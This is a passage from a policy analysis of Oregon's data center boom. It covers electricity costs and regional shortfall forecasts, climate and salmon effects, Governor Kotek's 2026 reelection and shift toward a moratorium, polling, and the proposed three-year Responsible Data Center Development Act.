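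Federal rules also give other customers some protection. The Bonneville Power Administration sells hydropower from federal dams at cost to customer-owned utilities, which can't use it to supply new users above 10 megawatts. Amazon's growth does not, then, directly use up the low-cost power that supplies its neighbors' homes. CoBank gives Bonneville's rates for 2022 and 2023 as 3.49 cents per kilowatt-hour for existing customers and 7.88 cents for power from new sources.

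Households in Umatilla Electric's territory may be as well protected on power costs as PGE's, but they could be more exposed if Amazon cut back or left. CoBank does not mention a minimum contract length or an exit fee, though the cooperative may have negotiated such terms privately. CoBank's account relies on an interview with the cooperative's chief executive, Robert Echenrode, and the bank has an interest in making its customers look good.

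Homes received only 3.7 percent of the 8.4 billion kilowatt-hours the cooperative delivered in 2024, so even a small mistake in dividing costs between households and data centers could noticeably raise household bills. If households had to cover 1 percent of the cost of serving data centers, their bills could rise by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

Columbia Riverkeeper points out that the cooperative has raised residential rates at least three times in four years, including by 11 percent in October 2025. Higher prices for equipment, labor or Bonneville's power could also explain these increases, so they don't prove that costs are shifting to residential customers. Settling the question would require comparing what each customer class pays with what it costs to serve. The commission does this publicly for PGE but not for the cooperative.

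The state has much less control over what Amazon pays for electricity near Boardman than over whether it can get an air permit there. The Legislature could extend the POWER Act to customer-owned utilities. Because Umatilla Electric already passes on its power costs, this might mainly bring public scrutiny and guaranteed exit fees rather than lower bills.

### How much power the region will need

In April 2026, the consulting firm Energy + Environmental Economics (E3) forecast that the greater Northwest would have an electricity shortfall of 9 gigawatts by 2030 and as much as 18 gigawatts by 2035. Twenty-two electric utilities commissioned the study, which covers Oregon, Washington, Idaho, Montana and parts of Utah and Wyoming (Samayoa 2026, *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say*).

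E3 assumed fairly modest data center growth, with new facilities using about 3 gigawatts by 2030. Most of the shortfall would have other causes. Population and the economy are growing, coal plants have closed, and developers have trouble connecting new wind and solar farms. Bonneville owns three-quarters of the region's grid and has been slow to add transmission lines. By rough subtraction, the region would still be about 6 gigawatts short in 2030 if nobody built another data center. If companies built more than E3 assumed, the shortfall would be larger.

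Sylvan Energy Analytics, a Portland firm that reviewed E3's initial findings, put the gap at 6 gigawatts but said it could be as small as 1 gigawatt. Co-founder Elaine Hart called the uncertainty "unprecedented" and "very scary for planners".

Planners distrust data center forecasts partly because the projects vary so much. One may need as much power as Ashland, a city of about 21,000 people, and another as much as Eugene, which has nearly 10 times as many. Companies also keep their plans confidential, and some request capacity they may never use. PGE's deposit is partly meant to discourage such requests. *Direct Testimony of Aja K. DeCoteau* (2025) cites a forecast by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, that data centers would need between 2,200 and 4,800 average megawatts of new supply by 2030.

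Forecasts can also be too low. In 2024 the research organization EPRI estimated that data centers would use between 13.4 and 24 percent of Oregon's electricity by 2030. ECOnorthwest put the share at 23 percent already in 2025, though the two organizations may have counted differently.

Data center growth in Oregon may be slowing. *Oregon Data Centers* (Thompson and Lenoir, 2026), an S&P Global report, found that supply grew by 29 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and projected growth of 7 percent a year for the next five years. At those rates, supply more than tripled by 2025 and would grow by about another 40 percent by 2030.

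If utilities build too much, customers may pay for plants and lines that nobody needs, but building too little could leave the region short of electricity during a cold snap or heat wave.

### What could happen in a shortage

Hart suggested cutting power to data centers before households and small businesses in an emergency. In some of her firm's scenarios, the region would then need only slightly more new supply than companies already plan to build. Technology companies could move some computing elsewhere for a few hours. Texas already widely uses this approach, and Google has tried it in The Dalles, but Hart doubted that enough companies would volunteer without a law.

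Regulators have taken some steps toward making data centers flexible about when they use power. Pacific Power's new contracts will require this flexibility. Verrus, the company behind the Salem project, asked the commission to create cheaper PGE rates for data centers that can cut at least 20 megawatts or a quarter of their peak demand, whichever is greater. The commission declined to create a separate class for them but said it would consider credits in individual contracts. Backup batteries would make it easier for data centers to cut their demand.

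A shortage could also harm salmon. DeCoteau, who directs the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission, testified that data centers would increase the region's reliance on dams to balance supply and demand. She said that emergency operation of the dams to meet peak demand directly harmed salmon during the 2001 energy crisis. Four tribes, including the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation, have treaty rights to fish in the Columbia basin.

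### The effect on the climate

Moore described the climate effect of Northwest data centers as "modest to date". Her report found that emissions from power generation were lower in 2022 than in 2010 in both Oregon and Washington, largely because state policies made utilities stop burning coal. Oregon's last coal plant, at Boardman, closed in 2020.

That comparison leaves out power generated elsewhere, so Moore also looked at "unspecified" power, which utilities buy on the wholesale market without knowing its source. Much of it comes from gas or coal. Five of the six utilities that took on most of the two states' data center growth rely on it far more than they did a decade ago. But unspecified power for all customers accounted for only about 7 percent of Oregon's greenhouse gas emissions.

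Columbia Riverkeeper wrote in February 2026 that data center growth "threatens to derail" state requirements for clean electricity. Its evidence is mostly projections. It warned that data centers could need 35 million megawatt-hours a year by 2029, as much as four cities the size of Seattle. That figure is the top of a range from the Northwest Power and Conservation Council that starts at about 21 million.

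Columbia Riverkeeper also wrote that Umatilla Electric's emissions had "skyrocketed" as it bought unspecified power for data centers. This is compatible with Moore's finding, because a large increase at one utility can be a small part of a state's total. In 2024 the cooperative delivered about 7 billion kilowatt-hours to data centers. If all of that power came from unspecified sources, at the average emissions rate Washington State assumes for them, it would have produced about three million metric tons of carbon dioxide, or 5 percent of Oregon's total emissions. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the power may have come from cleaner sources.

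The two organizations agree on much of the future risk. Moore thought new gas plants in Oregon were unlikely, because state law bars regulators from approving them. In 2023 Amazon proposed 24 megawatts of gas-powered fuel cells, just under the 25 megawatts that would have required a state siting permit. It withdrew the plan after local opposition. But Moore expected that rapid growth could keep existing gas plants open longer and lead utilities to burn more gas and coal in neighboring states.

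The Oregon Public Utility Commission makes new data centers in Portland General Electric's territory wait until the utility has enough clean power to serve them and still meet its state emissions targets. A data center can move ahead in the queue by paying for a new clean source. Umatilla Electric has no state emissions targets and no such queue, so Amazon can keep adding demand there without these limits.

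## The governor's race and the proposed statewide moratorium

Tina Kotek won reelection on November 3, 2026, and wants the Legislature to pass a data center bill by about March 20. The election did not settle whether Oregon should have a statewide moratorium, because her Republican opponent, state Senator Christine Drazan, had also supported one. By late November, Kotek had not released the details of her bill.

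### The election

Kotek had beaten Drazan in 2022. The Associated Press called their rematch for Kotek in the early hours of November 4 (*Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon*, 2026), and Drazan conceded two days later (VanderHart, *‘I’m back to work’*, 2026).

With most votes counted, Kotek led by more than eight percentage points. According to OPB's *‘I’m back to work’* (2026), that would be the strongest result for a candidate for Oregon governor in decades, even though Kotek has had low approval ratings for years. She told reporters that voters had chosen the candidate closer to their "values and vision".

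The governor's race can't mean much for data centers. Voters who opposed a moratorium had no major-party candidate to support, and the Associated Press singled out Kotek's campaign pledges on homelessness, mental health and education. Local officials in Umatilla and Morrow counties, which usually vote Republican, could not expect Drazan to side with them against the permit pause simply because she is a Republican.

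The results in Washington County, which is west of Portland and includes Hillsboro, are better evidence. Candidates there who promised to rein in data centers won several races, according to *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co* (Brannan, 2026). Two of the winners, Tammy Carpenter and Myrna Muñoz, had beaten establishment or incumbent Democrats in the May primaries. *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (Baumhardt, 2026) attributed those wins largely to their opposition to data centers. Carpenter is also one of the plaintiffs suing over Hillsboro's tax breaks.

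All five winners Brannan interviewed also promised to tackle the cost of living, so some of their voters may have cared more about that than about data centers. And Washington County does not depend on data center payments the way the city of Umatilla does.

### How Kotek changed her position

Kotek began 2026 trying to attract business investment with longer tax breaks, and by October she had stopped most new data centers from getting permits.

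| 2026 | Kotek's position |
|---|---|
| January | Forms the Advisory Committee, partly to help Oregon benefit from data center growth |
| February and March | Backs longer property tax exemptions, then accepts an amendment that leaves out data centers |
| Early July | Calls Oregon a "cheap date" for the industry |
| August 7 | Supports local moratoriums and leaves the statewide question to the committee |
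| September 8 | Supports a statewide moratorium |
| October 9 | Pauses air and water permits |
| November 6 | Asks for a bill on "oversight and standards" |

The tax bill, House Bill 4084, was Kotek's central proposal of the 2026 session, but it met resistance from some Democrats, KLCC (2026) reported. In early March, Representative Nancy Nathanson proposed excluding new data centers from the bill's longer tax exemptions for at least a year, mainly to let the Advisory Committee make recommendations first, according to the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026).

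Senator Jeff Golden, an Ashland Democrat, tried to go further and make data centers ineligible for all of the state's property tax incentives, but failed. Golden told Baumhardt in August that his colleagues had treated a mild idea as radical, and that opinion in the Legislature had changed dramatically within a few months.

Kotek's language changed too. In her office's August statement on local moratoriums, *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, she said that data center companies were taking Oregon "out to an expensive dinner" and leaving residents with the bill. She still wanted to see her committee's findings before the Legislature considered a new law.

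In August, the committee's co-chair, Margaret Hoffmann, made clear that the committee would not recommend a statewide moratorium, News From The States reported. Kotek endorsed one anyway in September.

Politics is a likelier explanation. The Corvallis Advocate reported that Drazan repeatedly attacked Kotek for having supported tax breaks for data centers. Kotek's original bill would indeed have given data centers longer exemptions, although she had accepted their removal by the end of March. Most voters disliked the tax breaks, so Kotek couldn't answer by defending them. By October 22 both candidates favored a moratorium, according to OPB.

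Fear of losing the election can't fully explain Kotek's actions. She started to move away from the tax breaks in March, months before the general election campaign, paused the permits in October without announcing it, and continued to press for a bill after the election. She may have concluded, as Golden did, that the issue had changed while the Legislature was out of session.

### What the polls measured

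A poll in August found that 73 percent of Oregonians opposed tax breaks for data centers, 71 percent opposed the facilities themselves and 66 percent wanted cities to ban their construction. Brannan wrote that the findings were consistent across political parties.

OPB's own poll, published in October, found that nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban. The two results are close, but they measure different opinions. Someone could want Hillsboro to refuse data centers and still think Boardman should be free to accept them. Support for a temporary ban also doesn't show how long voters want it to last, since someone who favors nine months may think three years is too long.

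Neither poll is a good measure of opinion where the largest data centers are. Morrow and Umatilla counties have about 2 percent of Oregon's population, so a statewide poll of 800 people would normally include about 17 of their residents. Even if all 17 opposed a ban, the result would hardly change.

A survey the Advisory Committee ran before OPB's poll also found widespread opposition to new data centers. People who answer a government committee's survey tend to feel strongly about its subject already. Unless the committee chose its respondents at random, its survey is weaker evidence of public opinion than either poll, though it may be a good source of specific complaints.

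These limits matter less for the tax breaks, because legislators seem to agree with the public on that point more than on any other.

### The Advisory Committee's missed deadlines

Kotek gave the seven-member committee two aims that can conflict. She asked for policies to help Oregon "take strategic advantage" of the economic opportunity from data centers and other large electricity users. She also wanted those policies to keep utility costs, new infrastructure and environmental damage at levels Oregonians could sustain, especially those with low incomes.

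In a letter to the committee, Senator Wyden's office acknowledged that data centers were critical to national security and could create good union jobs, but also passed on constituents' concerns about how companies were developing them.

The committee started late. KTVZ, a central Oregon television station, reported that the committee first met on what must have been February 27, the Friday before Nathanson's amendment, although Baumhardt wrote that it had met every month since January. The committee went on to hold seven fact-finding meetings.

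As of June, the committee was due to discuss a draft report on July 31 and publish final recommendations in October, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Instead, it published its 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions" in September and took public comments on them until October 24.

The missing analysis of costs and benefits would have been difficult to produce. The committee would have needed to know how much water and power each company used, what pollution its generators caused and, hardest of all, which data centers would have come to Oregon without a tax break. Companies keep some of this information confidential, and nobody can directly observe what they would have done without the tax break. But the committee could have published a range of estimates and explained its assumptions, which would have been more useful to legislators than a list of questions.

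The delay also meant that Oregonians voted before the committee made any recommendations. On December 2, the committee called for halving future tax breaks, leaving legislators almost seven weeks to study the proposal before the session starts on January 19.

Kotek said she was pausing permits until July partly because the committee had not finished its work. The committee's tax proposals are now public, so she has to rely more on her other reason, that the Legislature needs time to act.

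### The Responsible Data Center Development Act

The proposal for a three-year moratorium is called the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Golden and three other Democrats said in August that they would introduce it in the 2027 session. The other three are Senator Courtney Neron Misslin of Wilsonville and Representatives Lesly Muñoz of Woodburn and Farrah Chaichi of Beaverton. Carpenter and Myrna Muñoz, who is Lesly Muñoz's sister, endorsed it while still candidates.

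The Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, conservation groups and some farm owners back the proposed statewide moratorium. So do the groups that organized the September rally. None of the legislators whom Baumhardt named as sponsors represents Eastern Oregon.

#### Which data centers it would stop

Supporters describe the act's scope in slightly different ways. Baumhardt's headline refers to "new large data centers", while Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes a ban on "new and expanding large-scale" data centers. The difference matters in Morrow and Umatilla counties, where Amazon could keep adding buildings to its campuses if the ban covered only new data centers.

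Neither account gives a size in megawatts or lists any exemptions. Legislators in other states have chosen very different limits. The Rockefeller Institute, a public policy research group in New York, compared their bills in June. The last column below shows how each limit would apply to a 40-megawatt building, the average capacity that Guidi and colleagues found for US hyperscale facilities.

| Smallest data center covered | States with such a bill | Would it stop a 40-megawatt building? |
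|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont, Wisconsin | No |
| 50 megawatts | South Dakota | No |
| 20 megawatts | New York | Yes |
| 5 megawatts | South Carolina | Yes |
| 1 megawatt | Virginia | Yes |

A high limit could still work if the law counted a whole campus as one data center. Four 40-megawatt buildings, for example, would together exceed every limit in the table. If the law counted each building separately, a 100-megawatt limit would not stop a company from building the same campus. Oregon's sponsors could avoid this problem by using the POWER Act's 20-megawatt threshold, which utilities already have to apply.

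Most of the bills in other states cover only new construction, but Wisconsin's would also stop existing data centers from operating. The sponsors of Oregon's moratorium have not proposed this, so Amazon's existing data centers could keep running their generators and using water as they do now.

Almost three-quarters of the floor space in the planned and unfinished data centers that ECOnorthwest identified is in western Oregon, although some of these projects are too far along for a ban to stop. A single campus on Amazon's Exascale site near Boardman could shift the balance toward Eastern Oregon.

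#### When it would start and end

The sponsors' ban would last three years. Kotek said in September that she supported a moratorium until Oregon could ensure that development happened "on our terms". States Newsroom noted that she had not endorsed one as long or as broad as the demonstrators wanted.

Kotek's condition is harder for a company to plan around than a fixed date, because she has not said which terms she means or who would decide that Oregon had met them. A ban under her condition could be much shorter than the act's if the Legislature passed new standards in March and she considered them sufficient. The ban could also last longer than three years if legislators failed to agree.

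The start date could be a problem under either approach. Oregon laws normally take effect no earlier than 91 days after the Legislature adjourns, unless legislators declare an emergency in the text. That is probably why the pause on tax breaks they passed in March 2026 began only in June. The 2027 session can run until late June, so an ordinary moratorium law might not take effect until late September, nearly three months after Kotek's permit pause ends on July 1.

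DEQ could issue permits in between, and it may have many finished drafts by then. Legislators could prevent this by adding an emergency clause, or Kotek could extend her pause if a court has not struck it down. Otherwise, the companies that had waited longest could get their permits just before the ban began.

### The act's chances

Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026) reported in late November that the three-year moratorium appeared to have little traction. The article has no byline and relies partly on private conversations, but its account is consistent with the moratorium having only six named supporters in a 90-seat Legislature.

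Legislators have plenty of other ideas. More than a dozen of them, mostly Democrats, have drafted or supported data center proposals, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026). Representative Willy Chotzen of Portland is coordinating the plans in the House. The proposals include:

- ending property tax breaks for data centers
- taxing their equipment, energy or water
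- making companies disclose how much power and water they use
- banning non-disclosure agreements for planned projects
- requiring clean energy, and long-lasting batteries in place of diesel generators

Focal News reported broad agreement on ending the tax breaks. A disclosure requirement may also be fairly easy to pass, since the industry has signaled that it could accept one. A new tax on equipment would be harder to pass, because the Oregon Constitution requires a three-fifths vote in each chamber to raise revenue.

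Kotek's bill is supposed to cover water, energy use, sources of electricity and transparency. Her staff met legislators online in November but gave them no specifics. The listed subjects and the phrase she used after the election, "oversight and standards," both concern how companies run data centers. She may still want a moratorium as well, but since September she has put more emphasis on standards.

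The industry is preparing too. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon and Google, spent the fall running advertisements about jobs, energy efficiency and the industry's economic contribution.

### Hillsboro and the limits on local moratoriums

Oregon cities and counties can't simply ban data centers for three years. State law restricts local moratoriums on development, mainly to stop communities from using them to keep out housing. A local government must notify the state at least 45 days before its final hearing, which helps explain why Salem's council could only begin the process in August.

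The council must then justify the moratorium in writing. Unless the reason is a shortage of public facilities, such as water or sewer capacity, the council must show a compelling need, including that its existing rules would not prevent serious harm and that other solutions would not work. The moratorium can last 120 days. The council can extend it by up to six months only if it holds another hearing and is making progress on the problem.

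Hillsboro's moratorium, adopted on July 27, has this 120-day limit. It would have run out around November 24 without an extension, and a six-month extension would take it to late May. According to OPB, Hillsboro officials have embraced the effort to slow and regulate data centers, unlike officials in Eastern and Central Oregon. Focal News reported that data centers occupy nearly 500 acres in the city.

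A large city with a full planning department may be able to rewrite its rules in 120 days. Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition said at the September rally that rural communities had not managed to update their rules and needed the state to give them time. This is one of the better arguments for a statewide moratorium, because the obstacle is state law rather than a lack of local will.

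The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, adds in its guide *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* that a local ban may push data centers into a neighboring area with weaker protections. The Oregon governments with the most hyperscale data centers are among the least interested in stopping them. Umatilla, for example, has gone to court to restart permitting. Local moratoriums could therefore spread across the whole Willamette Valley, in western Oregon, without affecting Amazon's campuses.

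For the same reason, a statewide moratorium would intrude more on local choice in the east. Morrow County's commissioners, who think counties should decide, would lose a decision they now make, while Hillsboro's council would get more time to do what it already wants.

### Is three years too long?

Supporters of the moratorium mainly want time to study the effects of data centers. Columbia Riverkeeper's *Take Action* asks residents to tell legislators that the full economic and environmental impact is unknown, and that the state should assess it before allowing more data centers. The complaint about missing information is fair, since ECOnorthwest found gaps in water records and DEQ has not modeled what would happen if many data centers ran their generators at once.

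But a moratorium doesn't produce information by itself. The state could spend three years waiting for figures that companies still refused to release. Disclosure rules would help more, and the Legislature could pass them with or without a moratorium. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* makes this objection in its title. The objection is a good one against a moratorium alone, but much weaker against one that comes with new rules and money to study the industry.

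The POWER Act gives some idea of how long new rules take. Legislators passed it in 2025, and Pacific Power's rules take effect about a year and a half later, in January 2027. If air and water rules took as long, a bill passed in March 2027 would be fully in force in the fall of 2028.

By that measure, Kotek's permit pause is too short. It would end a few months after the Legislature acted, and companies could then get permits under the old rules while agencies were still writing new ones. A three-year ban looks longer than necessary, unless the state also wants several years of groundwater or air monitoring before deciding how much more growth to allow. A ban of 18 months to two years that ended early if the new rules took effect sooner would fit the purpose better than either proposal.

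New York's legislators also settled on a shorter pause, cutting it from three years to one before they passed their bill in June. The bill has the same name as Oregon's act. Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reported that it also called for a statewide environmental study and for a public hearing before a company builds. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium in April.

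The closest parallel to Oregon's act is in Virginia, the only state with more hyperscale data centers. A state senator there proposed a three-year statewide moratorium in October, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. If both states adopted a moratorium, companies would have to look outside the country's two largest hyperscale locations, and neither state would lose projects to the other. If only Oregon adopted one, companies could build more in Virginia instead.

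### Would the projects move elsewhere?

Focal News reported that even some skeptics of data centers privately fear a three-year ban could send projects to states that let data centers run on coal and gas, which would be worse for the climate and leave Oregon with no say in how the industry develops.

The climate argument is strongest for projects served by Portland General Electric and Pacific Power, which must meet Oregon's clean energy targets. If a data center planned for Hillsboro were built in a state with no such requirement, its emissions could well be higher.

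The argument is less convincing for Amazon's projects in the Lower Umatilla Basin. Umatilla Electric Cooperative has no such targets, so moving a project from there to a state with stricter rules could reduce emissions. One alternative is Amazon's planned site near Walla Walla, in Washington, which has its own clean electricity law.

Companies might also wait for the ban to end instead of moving. Amazon has land, power lines and trained workers near Boardman, and three years is a small part of a campus's life. Amazon would be more likely to leave if it expected the Legislature to keep renewing the ban. A firm end date would reduce that risk, and so would publishing the new standards early, so that companies could design projects to meet them while the ban was still in place.
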